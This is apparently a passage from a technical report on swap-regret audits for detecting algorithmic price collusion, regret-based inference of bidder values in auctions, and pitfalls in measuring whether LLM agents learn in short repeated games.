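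The problem can arise even in a market without private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct one in which a seller steers a rival that uses a rule such as Hedge. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price in a constant fraction of rounds and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet the ordinary regret of both vanishes. A seller can also steer a rival whose swap regret vanishes, but then the steering seller has large swap regret and fails the audit.

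The regulator needs three things from each round: the price posted, the quantity sold, and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price. The audit then works as follows:

1. For each round, estimate the demand at every price from the quantity sold, using importance weighting as Exp3 does.
2. For each price, find the replacement that would have raised estimated profit most, and add up these gains. This gives the estimated swap regret.
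3. Repeat the second step for every plausible cost, since the regulator does not know the seller's cost, and keep the lowest result.
4. Add a margin for error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target regret per round.

The margin for error again comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.

### Why the verdict covers one run

Hartline and colleagues estimate what they call "expected" regret, with the expectation taken only over the draw of the price within each round. In this report's terms, it is mixed-strategy swap regret for one run, against the prices rivals actually charged.

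The audit judges what happened in the market, not the algorithm that caused it. Hartline and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a seller who tosses a coin once to decide whether to run a collusive or a competitive algorithm. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller passes, even if the regulator knows about the coin, because the data look exactly like those of a seller who always runs the competitive algorithm.

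### How many rounds an audit needs

With m possible prices between 0 and 1, each posted with probability at least π in every round, the audit reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ after

8 ln(2m²/δ) · (m/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

rounds. The right verdict is a pass if the seller's regret at its true cost is at most r, and a fail if its regret is above 2r at every plausible cost. The theorem as printed has a 2 in place of the 8, but the proof requires an error margin of at most r/2, which takes four times as many rounds.

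With ten prices, r = 0.05, π = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 27 billion rounds. At one sale per second, that is more than 850 years. Posting each price more often would reduce the number of rounds, but exploration can cost the seller up to mπ per round, which is 0.1 here. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and say the method suits online markets with frequent transactions.

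The paper's simulation is far below this scale. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning for a million rounds, with 19 prices and 1 per cent random exploration. At 95 per cent confidence, the formal error margin for such a record is about 150, although regret cannot exceed 1. The full test would therefore fail every seller, including competitive ones. The paper instead compares the estimated regret alone with a threshold of 0.006.

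The true sampling error is much smaller than the margin, but still too large. In most of the simulated markets the sellers settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 could have gained 0.006 per round by switching from 0.60 to 0.50. It posted 0.50 only about once in 1,900 rounds, so after one million rounds the estimate of this gain has a standard error of about 0.008. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 60 million rounds.

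### Objections to the audit

The 2024 audit cannot pass a seller who never posts certain prices, though the seller may have good reasons to avoid them. The 2025 version fills in the missing data with the worst case. Demand falls as the price rises, so demand at an unused price can be no higher than at the nearest lower price that the seller did use. If there is no such price, the audit assumes that every buyer would have bought. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit that reliably detects high swap regret can be more lenient than this one.

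Exploration is still necessary in practice. Suppose seller 1 always posts the competitive price of 0.50 and sells to 40 per cent of buyers. Its record doesn't rule out that it would have sold as much at 0.95, which would have earned it 0.18 more per round whatever its cost, so it fails a regret test based on that record.

The unknown cost causes the opposite error. In the simulation, seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. Against a rival who charges 0.65, the best available price for a seller with a cost of 0.3 is 0.60. If the regulator considers that cost plausible, the seller passes at the 0.006 threshold. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating the market to narrow the range of costs, or requiring algorithms to log the costs that sellers enter.

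The audit also fails sellers that do not collude but whose algorithms optimise badly. The 2025 paper accepts this, arguing that good algorithms are easy to obtain and that a firm has no sound business reason to use a bad one. Finally, the number of rounds must be fixed in advance. Hartline and colleagues leave continuous auditing as an open question. Confidence sequences would be a natural tool for this because they allow stopping at any time.

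### Working out values from low regret

The audit borrows its treatment of unknown costs from a method for auctions. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) infer how much advertisers value a click from their bids in search auctions. They assume only that bidders learn well enough to have low regret, whereas economists had usually assumed a Nash equilibrium and worked backwards to the values that would make the bids best responses.

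Suppose that the record of one bidder, together with the rules of the auction, gives these averages per auction:

| Bid | Clicks | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Always a certain lower bid | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| The bids in the record | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Always a certain higher bid | 0.5 | 0.20 |

If a click is worth v to the bidder, always bidding higher would have gained it 0.2v − 0.08, and always bidding lower would have gained it 0.10 − 0.2v. The first gain is positive when v is above 0.4 and the second when v is below 0.5, so at least one is positive for every v, and the regret is never zero. The regret is at most 0.02 for any v from 0.4 to 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.01, when v = 0.45, so the method estimates the value as 0.45.

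Each alternative bid adds one linear constraint, so the pairs of value and regret that fit the record form a convex set. As Hartline points out, the set involves no statistical error if the analyst can compute what the bidder would have won and paid with every other bid. The bidder's true value and realised regret in this run always lie in the set.

Choosing one value from the set requires an assumption about this run. Suppose the bidder uses Hedge with ten possible bids over 10,000 auctions, sees what every bid would have earned, and has payoffs between 0 and 1. Its realised regret is at most 0.023 per auction with probability at least 95 per cent. The values of v consistent with that regret lie between 0.39 and 0.51, so this range is a 95 per cent confidence interval. A bound on expected regret gives no such interval, because the bidder may have had large regret in this run and negative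 regret in other runs.

Experiments can check the estimates, because the experimenter assigns the values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics (2016)* applied the method to 120 bidders and found a single value for each of them except one. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, report that such estimates were rather imprecise, and that the improvement was minor and usually not statistically significant. Their own method combines the possible values, treating those with lower regret as more likely, instead of choosing only the value with the lowest regret. They tested it on experiments with simple two-player games and on their own advertising auctions. According to Hartline, it predicted better than classical models.

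### Language models in short games

Large language models can also play repeated games, and researchers often record only their actions. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret? (2024)* tested several pre-trained models with full-information feedback. Some tests used payoffs that changed arbitrarily, others used payoffs that followed patterns with limited variation, and others were standard or randomly generated repeated games. In a large share of cases, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. This result may not hold for newer models.

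Slower-than-linear growth in a short game is weak evidence of learning. Consider a player of matching pennies who tosses a fair coin every round against an opponent who shows heads with probability 0.6. The player learns nothing, and in the long run its regret is 0.1 per round. Its expected realised regret nevertheless starts out growing much more slowly than the number of rounds:

| Rounds | Expected realised regret | Growth since the previous row, as a power of T |
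|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.01 | – |
| 25 | 2.91 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 50.0 | 1.00 |

Chance creates some regret from the first few rounds. This part grows like √T and dominates until the accumulated loss of 0.1 per round overtakes it. A researcher who stopped after 25 rounds would estimate a growth rate of T^0.66 and might wrongly conclude that the player has no regret in the long run. Averaging over more games would make the estimate of 0.66 more precise but would not correct this error.

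The player's regret would become apparent in longer games. Its mixed-strategy regret would show this from the start, at exactly 0.1 per round. Recorded actions alone do not reveal mixed-strategy regret, but a researcher who controls a language model can give it the same history many times and estimate its probabilities from the answers. If that is too expensive, the researcher can compare the model's regret curve with that of a player who faces the same payoffs but ignores its feedback.
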